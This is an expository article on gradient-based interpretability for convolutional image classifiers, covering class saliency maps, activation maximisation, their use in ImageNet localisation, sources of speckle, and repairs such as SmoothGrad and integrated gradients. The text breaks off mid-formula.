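# Class saliency maps and class appearance images for convolutional image classifiers

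## What is a class score, and what can its gradient tell us?

Class saliency maps and class appearance images are pictures that researchers compute from an image classifier to study what it has learned. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "lemon". It computes a number called the class score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A class saliency map is computed for one photograph and one class, and marks the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. To make a class appearance image, which depends on the class but not on any particular photograph, an optimisation procedure starts from a blank or random picture and gradually adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives it a high score for, say, "goose". Both methods use the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside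 Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought the two methods together for a classifier of ordinary photographs.

### From pixels to class scores

A program represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the best-known early convolutional classifier in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It won the 2012 round of an annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. It takes a square image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1,000 class scores.

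Most of the computation in between is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, covering 11 by 11 pixels and three colour channels in the first layer of that network. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network repeats this across the image with the same weights, so a filter that responds to a diagonal edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. In a small demonstration in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), two networks learned to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image and were then tested near the corners. The convolutional network got every corner case right, while the accuracy of the one without shared filters fell from 100% to 73.3%.

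Two operations follow the filters. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, 3 by 3 in the 2012 network, which shrinks the grid and makes exact position matter a little less. The next layer applies its own filters to the result, and filters in later layers respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found corners in the second layer of a similar network and whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in the fifth.

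The top layers use fully connected units instead of sliding filters. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. The last layer has one unit per class, and the output of the unit for class c on image I is the class score S_c(I), or logit.

Scores can be any size and either sign. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes k. If three classes score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose now that the second and third scores drop to −2 while the first stays where it was. The first class climbs to 96%, though nothing about its own score has changed. For this reason Simonyan and colleagues worked with the score and not the probability: an optimiser can push up the probability of "goose" merely by making the picture less like everything else. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025),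 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made the same choice twelve years later on the same grounds.

### Differentiating with respect to the pixels

A new network has random weights, so its scores are useless for classification. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each weight, training computes the derivative of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps over many batches of labelled images.

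The 2012 network has 60 million parameters, so computing each derivative separately would be impractical. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass. The network first runs forwards and stores the output of every layer. The backward pass then starts at the top layer and moves down, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives arriving from above by each layer's local derivative. A layer of weighted sums passes derivatives down through the same weights it used in the forward pass. A ReLU passes the derivative unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero where its input was negative. Max-pooling sends the derivative to the position that held the maximum and nothing to its neighbours.

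A toy network with two pixels illustrates the procedure. Let the hidden unit be h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the class score be S = 3h. For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, h is 0.8 and S is 2.4. The derivative of S with respect to h is 3. Because the ReLU's input is positive, this derivative passes back through it unchanged. The derivative of S is therefore 3 × 2 = 6 with respect to x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 with respect to x₂. The same backward pass also gives derivatives for the weights, such as 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the weight on x₁.

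The course notes *Backpropagation* point out that the algorithm treats parameters and data alike, as inputs to the layers. Training changes the weights while the images stay fixed. To make saliency maps and class appearance images, researchers keep the trained weights fixed and compute the derivatives with respect to the pixels. These derivatives form the input gradient, which has one entry for every number in the image.

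Each entry of the gradient is a rate of change at one particular image, so it can give poor predictions for larger changes. In the toy network, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score by 0.6, as the derivative of 6 predicts. Lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0 takes the score down to 0, not to the predicted −0.6, because the ReLU outputs zero once x₁ falls below 0.1. Below that point, the gradient is zero for both pixels. A real classifier has hundreds of thousands of ReLUs that can switch off in this way.

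The input gradient at a photograph helps show which of its pixels affect the class score. We can also use the gradient to search for the image that would score highest for the class, by repeatedly computing the gradient and changing the image slightly in the direction that increases the score. This search may end at a local maximum rather than the highest possible score.

A few steps along a gradient, starting from a real photograph, can also make the network give a wrong label, even though the changes are too faint for a person to notice. Zhu and Cangelosi stress how close this is to the methods described here. An adversarially trained (or robust) model is a classifier trained on images altered slightly to mislead it. It learns to give the correct label anyway, so small pixel changes no longer change its label as they do an ordinary classifier's.

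### Where the two methods come from

Gradient ascent is the older of the two methods in this line of work. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to know what the units deep inside a network respond to. First-layer filters can be viewed directly because their weights line up with pixels, but this doesn't work for higher layers. Collecting the existing images that activate a unit most leaves open how many to collect and what they have in common. So they searched over all possible inputs of a fixed norm for one that maximises the unit's activation, and called the technique activation maximisation.

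Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. The search started from random pixel values, followed the gradient of one hidden unit's activation, rescaled the image after each step, and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. They ran it from nine random starts per unit and expected trouble, since nothing guarantees that different starts lead to the same image, but most did. Some third-layer units in the digit networks yielded shapes like rough digits, and the pattern for one unit mostly barely activated the others.

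On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search stopped converging to a single answer, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the small images were so simple. Zeiler and Fergus later objected that the method needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that a single best input doesn't show how far the input can vary before the unit stops responding. Both objections also apply to class appearance images.

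A separate precedent for the saliency map came from outside deep learning. Standard methods at the time could rank features by their importance across a whole dataset, but Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) knew of no classifier other than decision trees that gave reasons for an individual decision. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they proposed explaining a decision with the gradient of the class probability at that data point. A large entry in the gradient marks a feature with a strong local influence, and its sign gives the direction of that influence.

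One of their tests used 16 by 16 images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier gave no probabilities, so they fitted a second, smooth classifier that agreed with it on 98% of the test digits, and differentiated that. For many of the twos, the gradient marked the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. Another test is better evidence because its results could be checked against known chemistry. They trained a model to predict from 142 structural features whether a chemical causes mutations, and averaged the gradients over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be harmful ranked near the top. The gradients also showed an exception that a global ranking would hide. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but in steroids they had almost no effect on the prediction, which agrees with an established finding in toxicology.

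Baehrens and colleagues were frank about one weakness. Where the probability has reached its peak, or lies flat, the gradient is zero and explains nothing. With a softmax classifier this is a practical nuisance, as the derivative shows:

∂P_c/∂I = P_c × (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂I)

When the network is nearly certain of class c, P_c is close to 1, so the sum is almost equal to ∂S_c/∂I and the bracket is close to zero. The gradient of the score need not shrink, which is another reason to use it.

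Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) applied activation maximisation to larger images in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with a billion parameters on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, each 200 by 200 pixels, using 1,000 machines for three days. One unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". When they searched for the input that maximised this unit's activation, they got a recognisable face. The same search on other units produced a cat's face and a human body. Their network used local filters but did not share weights across positions, so it was not convolutional in the sense above. Because the network was trained without labels, they first had to find the face unit by testing every unit on a separate set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces.

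In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that with a classifier trained on labels, there is no need to search for the unit that corresponds to a class, because the unit for "goose" is the one that outputs the goose score. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply activation maximisation to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. In the same paper, they computed the gradient of the class score at individual photographs, crediting Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique, and showed that a single backward pass was enough to produce a saliency map.

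All their pictures came from a single network, similar to the 2012 contest winner but somewhat narrower. It had five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 and 1,000 units. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and also blanked out random parts of the images during training. On the contest's validation images, its first choice was wrong 39.7% of the time (the top-1 error), and the correct label was missing from its five best guesses 17.7% of the time (the top-5 error).

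That was slightly better than a single network of the 2012 design, at 40.7% and 18.2%, but Krizhevsky and colleagues had already won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3% on the test images. Later classifiers have long since improved on all these figures. The 2013 pictures therefore come from a fairly weak classifier, which may partly explain a strange-looking goose. The methods need only a score that can be differentiated with respect to the pixels, so they also work on other designs. Zhu and Cangelosi have run activation maximisation on a vision transformer, which replaces the sliding filters with a mechanism that relates every part of the image to every other.

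## How is a class saliency map computed, and what does it measure?

A class saliency map ranks the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one class score. Simonyan and colleagues derived it from a case where the ranking is obvious, a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, w_c contains a weight for each number, and b_c is a constant bias. If a pixel has a weight of 5, raising its value by 0.1 raises the score by 0.5, whatever the other pixels are. With a weight of −5, the same change lowers the score by 0.5. Pixels can therefore be ranked by the absolute values of their weights.

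A convolutional network has no such fixed weights, because its ReLUs and max-pooling make the effect of one pixel depend on the others. Close to a particular photograph I₀, though, a linear function approximates the score well. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The input gradient w now has the same role as the linear classifier's weights, but it differs from one picture of a goose to another.

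### The recipe

One backward pass gives the whole of w. For a grey-scale image, the map is simply the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

M_ij = max over k of |w_ijk|

where i and j are the pixel's row and column and k runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7.

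Taking the maximum is a convention, and there are other reasonable choices. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, concede that it may seem arbitrary but note that almost every later paper follows it. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead define a pixel's sensitivity as the norm of its gradient, which for three colours would usually be the square root of the summed squares. The choice can change how pixels rank. Under the maximum, the pixel above ranks ahead of one whose three gradients are all 0.5 (0.7 to 0.5), but under the norm it ranks behind (0.73 to 0.87).

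In the 2013 paper, the network classified each photograph by running on ten versions of it, made by cropping and mirroring. Simonyan and colleagues also computed a saliency map for each version and averaged the ten. A single gradient from one crop will probably give a rougher picture than the published maps. They drew the maps for the highest-scoring class on randomly chosen test images, but the same method works for any of the 1,000 classes. It needs only a trained classifier, with no object outlines or bounding boxes.

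### A four-pixel example

The two-pixel network of the previous section showed that a gradient can mispredict larger changes. A slightly bigger one shows what this means for a saliency map. Take four pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the class score

S = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3·max(0, x₃ − x₄)

The first term is evidence for the class and is nonzero only when x₁ and x₂ are bright together. The second is evidence against the class and is nonzero when x₃ is brighter than x₄. For the image (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5), the first ReLU has input 0.3 and outputs it unchanged, while the second has input −0.3 and outputs zero. The score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the gradient is (2, 2, 0, 0).

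The saliency map therefore marks the first two pixels equally and leaves the other two black. Yet raising x₃ from 0.2 to 0.7 makes the second term 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the score drops to 0. The linear approximation predicts no change because x₃ has no effect until it passes 0.5, and the gradient at 0.2 does not reflect how the function behaves beyond that point. More generally, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero because the function is flat at that input, an effect called saturation.

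Simonyan and colleagues described the map as showing which pixels need the smallest change to affect the score most. This is true by definition for very small changes, but it may not hold for larger ones. Here, reducing the score to zero takes a change of 0.3 in x₁ or x₂, or a change of 0.5 in x₃ or x₄. The map ranks the pixels correctly, but it shows x₃ and x₄ as black, which suggests that they are irrelevant when they are not.

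### Sensitivity, contribution and location

The gradient measures the class score's sensitivity to each pixel, meaning how the score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. People also read saliency maps as showing how much of the present score is due to each pixel, or whether the pixel is part of the object, but the gradient doesn't measure either of these.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example to separate sensitivity from contribution. Suppose a model predicts capital in ten years from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient, which measures sensitivity, is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000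 of the predicted $115,000 and the second only $10,000. The order is reversed even though the model is linear and the gradient describes it perfectly. Ancona and colleagues describe saliency maps as a local method, one that helps find how to change an input to get a desired change in the output. They regard contribution as what people usually want from an explanation.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) illustrate the same distinction with a car detector in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. Sensitivity shows what would make an image more or less a car, but not what makes it a car. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gives the arithmetic behind this. A step down the gradient with a small step size δ lowers the score by about δ times the sum of the squared derivatives, so the squared derivatives divide only that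 small fall among the pixels. In the four-pixel example with δ = 0.01, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.52. The squared derivatives account for the 0.08 fall and leave the remaining 0.52 unexplained, and a smaller step would leave more of the score unexplained.

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value can turn sensitivity into contribution, as it does for the two investments. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the score, and the products of gradient and value add up to the score. With biases, they may not. In the four-pixel example, the products are 1.8 and 0.8, which sum to 2.6, but the score is 0.6. The difference of −2 comes from the constant −1 inside the first ReLU, which is multiplied by 2 and does not depend on any pixel.

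A more direct approach is to remove a pixel and measure how much the score changes, but this requires choosing a value to replace the pixel with. The table compares setting each pixel to black with setting it to white.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × value | Change in score if black | Change in score if white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
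| x₃ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| x₄ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

If removing a pixel means setting it to black, x₁, x₂ and x₄ are each responsible for the entire score, so their contributions add up to three times the score. If it means setting the pixel to white, x₃ matters most. None of these columns is wrong, because contribution depends on what the image is compared with. The gradient avoids that choice, but only because it measures something simpler than contribution, which is how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel.

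The class score can also be sensitive to a pixel that isn't evidence for the class. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the score, so the gradient there should be large even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. This example is more an argument about what the map should show than a measurement, but they observed something similar in a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly classified as a volcano, where the sensitivity map had large values in areas of plain sky.

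The derivation doesn't guarantee that the most sensitive pixels lie on the object, though Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect them to. Their expectation is plausible, because changes to a goose should usually affect the goose score more than changes to the grass. But a network that relies on water to recognise geese would have large gradients on the water, and a map that marked the water would be correct. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that sensitivity maps tend to correlate with the labelled object's location, but calls the match with regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

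### What is lost with the sign

Because the map keeps only absolute values, a viewer can't tell whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score. For example, the two-pixel network's gradients of 6 and −3 would appear as 6 and 3.

In an example from Baehrens and colleagues, most of the explanation was in the sign of the gradient. They trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, using four measurements of each flower, and computed gradients for the test flowers. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so taking absolute values would give both species the same explanation.

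Llorente and colleagues report that researchers usually keep the gradient's sign for handwritten digits and drop it for ImageNet photographs, because signed maps look clearer on digits and worse on photographs. A likely reason is that the digits are always white strokes on black, so a positive gradient always means that more ink at that pixel would raise the class score. In photographs, an object can be lighter or darker than its background. Brightening a white goose on a dark pond would make it stand out more, but brightening a dark goose on snow would make it stand out less. Signed maps can also be misleading when displayed. If a program rescales signed gradients to run from black to white, a gradient of zero comes out mid-grey, and pixels with no effect look moderately important.

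As a remedy, Llorente and colleagues draw two maps, one of the positive gradients and one of the negative. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They blacked out pixels in order of rank and recorded how often the network's prediction stayed the same. The area under the resulting curve is smaller when predictions change sooner. For a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the area was 0.23 with the usual map and 0.14 with the positive map. For ConvNeXt, their most accurate classifier on Imagenette, the areas were 0.49 and 0.37, respectively.

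These differences are large, but the test favours the positive map by design. That map ranks only pixels where darkening should lower the score, and the test then darkens them. The usual map also includes pixels where darkening should raise the score. The experiment therefore confirms that the sign helps predict whether darkening a pixel will raise or lower the score, but it is weaker evidence that the positive map picks out the pixels the network relies on.

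In the same paper, Llorente and colleagues also point out that a map of one class's score, unlike a map of its probability, ignores the other classes. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the goose score at a rate of 2 and the swan score at a rate of 3. The goose map gives that pixel a positive value, but if swan is the main rival, brightening the pixel makes the network less sure of "goose". They therefore also tried maps that keep a pixel only where the predicted class has the largest gradient of all the classes. To their surprise, these often did slightly worse than the simple positive maps, for example 0.16 against 0.12 for the small network on Imagenette.

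### Finding objects with saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues tested the idea that sensitive pixels lie on the object by entering the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC-2013), in which a program had to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, a program could make five guesses per image, each a label with a box. A guess counted as correct if the label was right and the area the box shared with a true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. The top-5 localisation error is the share of images with no correct guess.

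Under this rule, finding part of an object isn't enough. If the network's score depends mostly on a dog's face, and the face fills a fifth of the dog's box, then a perfect box around the face has an overlap of 0.2 and fails. Simonyan and colleagues anticipated that a saliency map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, so keeping the pixels above some threshold would miss the rest. They used colour to extend the marked part to the whole object.

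The procedure takes the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours, and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background's. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 2,500 object pixels and 15,000 background pixels. The program fits a Gaussian mixture model to each set, which describes the colours as a few clusters with some spread around each. GraphCut, an existing segmentation algorithm, then assigns every pixel in the image to the object or the background. It favours labels that fit the colour models, and boundaries that fall where neighbouring pixels differ in colour. The program keeps the largest connected piece of the object region and draws a box around it. It repeats the procedure for each of the five most likely classes, with a new saliency map each time.

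The method had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4%. The winner, *OverFeat* (2013), had 29.9%, but its network learned to predict boxes from training images on which people had drawn them. The saliency method was weakly supervised, meaning that it learned from image labels alone. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that their group's 2012 entry had a higher error on the same data, 50.0%, even though it had used boxes in training. That entry predated their move to convolutional networks and combined hand-designed image features with a detector that models an object as an arrangement of parts. The organisers estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test images, and the 99.9% intervals for the saliency method (45.9–47.0%) and the 2012 entry (49.5–50.6%) don't overlap.

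The improvement is real, but it may come from better labelling rather than from better object-finding, because a localisation guess also needs the right label and the group's classifier had become much better that year. The organisers' tables list each team's best error for labels alone, so we can roughly estimate how many of the correctly labelled images also had a correct box.

| Entry | Boxes used in training | Top-5 label error | Top-5 localisation error | Correct box, given a correct label |
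|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map with GraphCut, 2013 | No | 15.2% | 46.4% | about 63% |
| The same group's entry, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | about 68% |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | 16.4% | 34.2% | about 79% |
| *OverFeat*, 2013 | Yes | 14.2% | 29.9% | about 82% |

The last column assumes that each team's localisation entry labelled images as well as its best classification entry. If the saliency method used only the single network with a 17.7% error, its figure rises to 65%, still below the 68% of 2012. The newer classifier also recognised more of the difficult images, where boxes may be harder to draw, so we cannot fairly conclude that saliency boxes were worse. But better labels are enough to explain the whole gain over 2012.

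It's also hard to say how much of the 63% is due to the saliency map. The boxes depended in good part on colour segmentation, and objects in ImageNet photographs are often large and near the middle. Simonyan and colleagues reported no control, such as running GraphCut with the object colours taken from the centre of each picture. Still, getting most boxes right without training on any was a striking result for 2013, and it suggests that the largest gradients often fall on the object. It doesn't show whether the network uses the evidence at those pixels.

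Gradient saliency does not seem to have become better at locating objects when applied to stronger classifiers. *Self-produced Guidance for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (2018) lists its top-5 localization errors on the contest's validation images as 51.5% with the deeper VGG network and 50.6% with GoogLeNet. The comparison with the earlier 46.4% is loose because that error was measured on different images, the 2013 test set. A version of GoogLeNet adapted for class activation mapping had an error of 43.0% on the same validation images. Class activation mapping combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map of where the evidence for a class lies, without differentiating with respect to the pixels. The map tends to cover an object in a blob instead of scattered dots.

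*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced class activation mapping, reports an error of 37.1% on the test set, close to the 34.2% of the 2012 winner, which had trained on boxes. The result came partly from how the program used its five allowed guesses. It guessed only three classes and tried both a tight and a loose box for the top two. Later work on the task has continued to use activation maps. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses the same overlap threshold of one half and compares its boxes with those of three other activation-map methods. Its results still vary with the threshold that separates object from background. Simonyan and colleagues also had to choose thresholds for this, and settled on 5% and 30%.

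## Why are raw saliency maps noisy, and what do the repairs change?

A raw saliency map of a photograph tends to look like scattered bright dots. The dots are often denser on the object, but many fall on the background, and two neighbouring pixels of almost the same colour can have very different gradients. This scatter may be accurate, since a network could depend on scattered pixels, or it may come from small-scale variation in the derivative that has little to do with how the network tells classes apart.

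*SmoothGrad* allows for both explanations but gives some evidence of small-scale variation. It gradually changes one photograph's pixel values in a random direction, over a distance so short that the start and end images look the same to a person and the network classifies every image in between correctly. Over that distance, the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values change sharply, even compared with the largest entry in the gradient.

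### Jumps between linear pieces

In a ReLU network, the score is an exactly linear function of the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling step changes which value it keeps. The gradient is constant within each region of inputs where this holds, and it jumps at the region's edge. In the earlier two-pixel network, it jumps from (6, −3) to (0, 0) where the ReLU switches off. A deep network has a vast number of these regions.

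Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how quickly gradients at different inputs become unrelated as a network gets deeper. A route from the input to the output through one unit per layer passes gradient only if every ReLU along it is on. If half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs, then a unit that is on for one input is on for the other half the time. A route that passes gradient for one input therefore has a 1/2^L chance of passing it for the other after L layers. The correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers.

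To show the effect, they built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. Residual networks add each block's input to its output, which gives the gradient a path around the ReLUs, and their derivatives stayed much more correlated between nearby inputs. With standard rescaling of the layers, this correlation falls only as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

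This explains well why gradients are unstable, but it explains speckle less directly. The theory covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the shattering to lessen in training. The theory also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between pixels within one gradient. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, attribute the "white noise" look of pixel-level maps to shattering. A plausible link is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it treats neighbouring pixels much like one pixel in two slightly shifted photographs.

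Newer networks often have no such jumps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most recent designs replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, whose derivatives change continuously. But a continuous gradient can still change quickly, and vision transformers with smooth activations also produce grainy maps.

### Pooling and strides

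Max-pooling also adds graininess. Suppose a 2-by-2 block contains the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, and a gradient of 4 arrives from the layer above. All of it goes to the position with 0.51, and the other three get zero. If the first value rises by 0.02, the gradient goes there instead. Average-pooling would give each position a gradient of 1 in both cases.

A stride has a similar effect. Many networks shrink the grid by moving a filter two pixels at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 16-by-16 image of ones and a 2-by-2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three, although the image is uniform. Taking absolute values would hide this pattern, but not one produced by weights of different magnitudes.

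Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradients contain at each layer of a ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. The amount jumped at each max-pooling step in both trained and untrained networks, and was clearly lower with average-pooling. At least part of the speckle therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training.

They also tested whether the fine detail in the gradient helps to predict the score. When they filtered it out, the linear approximation had nearly the same error as with the full gradient, and a much lower error than with shuffled or random gradients. Their repair, FORGrad, applies this kind of filter with a cut-off tuned to each network. The filtered map still measures sensitivity, but only to changes that vary slowly across the image.

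Muzellec and colleagues call the fine detail an artefact, which is fair if the aim is a readable explanation. But the raw gradient is the exact derivative, and a max-pooling step's output doesn't change when the smaller values change slightly. A result from Herdt and colleagues also suggests that some of the pattern reflects real behaviour. They replaced the strided steps with smoother ones trained to imitate them, and computed saliency maps at hidden layers. The maps became smoother, while a ResNet34's accuracy fell only from 73.29% to 73.12%. But when they deleted the highest-ranked pixels, the score stayed higher than in the original network, by 11.8% on average across the ImageNet models. They suggest that the original network relied on fewer pixels because its strides made some count more than others.

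### Gradients on meaningless pixels

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the speckle in saliency maps falls on pixels that matter. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch contained no information about the class, but the gradients there were not zero. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can be misleading.

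The experiment shows that a pixel can have a large gradient without being useful evidence. It doesn't show that the gradient misrepresents the network's behavior, because a pixel that is useless for the task can still affect the score if training never taught the network to ignore it. Kim and colleagues similarly hypothesize that noise appears because irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones. In 100 test images, switching off hidden activations on the object lowered the predicted class's lead over its rivals much more than switching off those on the background. When left on, the background activations still passed gradient back.

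To reduce the noise, RectGrad blocks the gradient at hidden units where the product of the unit's output and the incoming gradient is below a threshold. Like DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, it changes the rules of the backward pass, so the result is no longer a derivative of the class score.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages its results. It adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes the gradient for each copy and takes the mean:

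SmoothGrad_c(I) = (1/n) Σ_i ∂S_c/∂I at I + ε_i, where ε_i ~ N(0, σ²)

Here n is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The authors got the best-looking maps with σ at 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The method therefore takes about 50 backward passes instead of one.

In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the raw gradient was (2, 2, 0, 0), so the map left out x₃ and x₄. Noise with σ = 0.2 switches off the first ReLU in about 14% of copies and switches on the second equally often. Averaging the gradients over these copies gives roughly (1.71, 1.71, −0.43, 0.43), so x₃ and x₄ now appear in the map.

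*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for a photograph is the original network's average score over all noisy copies of it. The estimate converges as the number of sampled copies, n, grows. Raising the noise level σ smooths the model more, and as σ approaches zero, the raw gradient and its speckle return.

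Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the average must keep the gradients' signs. If a pixel's gradient is 4 in half of the copies and −4 in the other half, the signed average is 0, and the smoothed model is flat in that direction. Averaging the absolute values gives 4, which measures how strongly the score reacts at typical nearby points, whether it rises or falls. This is not the gradient of the smoothed model or of any other smoothed version of the network. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids this problem because it discards only the sign of an exact gradient.

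Signed SmoothGrad therefore still measures sensitivity, but that of a smoothed version of the classifier. Noise at 20% of the pixel range is visible, and the network's training data may not have included such grainy images. The evidence that the maps are better is mostly visual. The authors inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw ones, but they had no correct maps for comparison. They acknowledged that the noise might sharpen the maps for some other reason, such as its different effects on different textures.

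### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over nearby images can't help when the score is flat across the whole neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with one input:

S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 also gives practically 0, because the noise would have to lower x by five standard deviations to reach the range where the score changes.

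Gradient times input, the previous section's simplest measure of contribution, gives 2 × 0 = 0 here, though people often present it as a remedy for saturation. It helps only if the gradient at the photograph still contains some trace of the earlier rise. Its advantage is that it needs only one backward pass. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that it is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score itself back through the layers, dividing it up along the way.

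Multiplying a saliency map by the image can make the map look sharper by copying edges from the photograph. It also hides any pixel with a value of zero. If black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map. Many ImageNet programs centre pixel values on zero, which hides an arbitrary mid-tone instead. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) used photographs of great grey owls to show this bias in RectGrad, which ends with the same multiplication.

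Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at the whole way up. It needs a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of information, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

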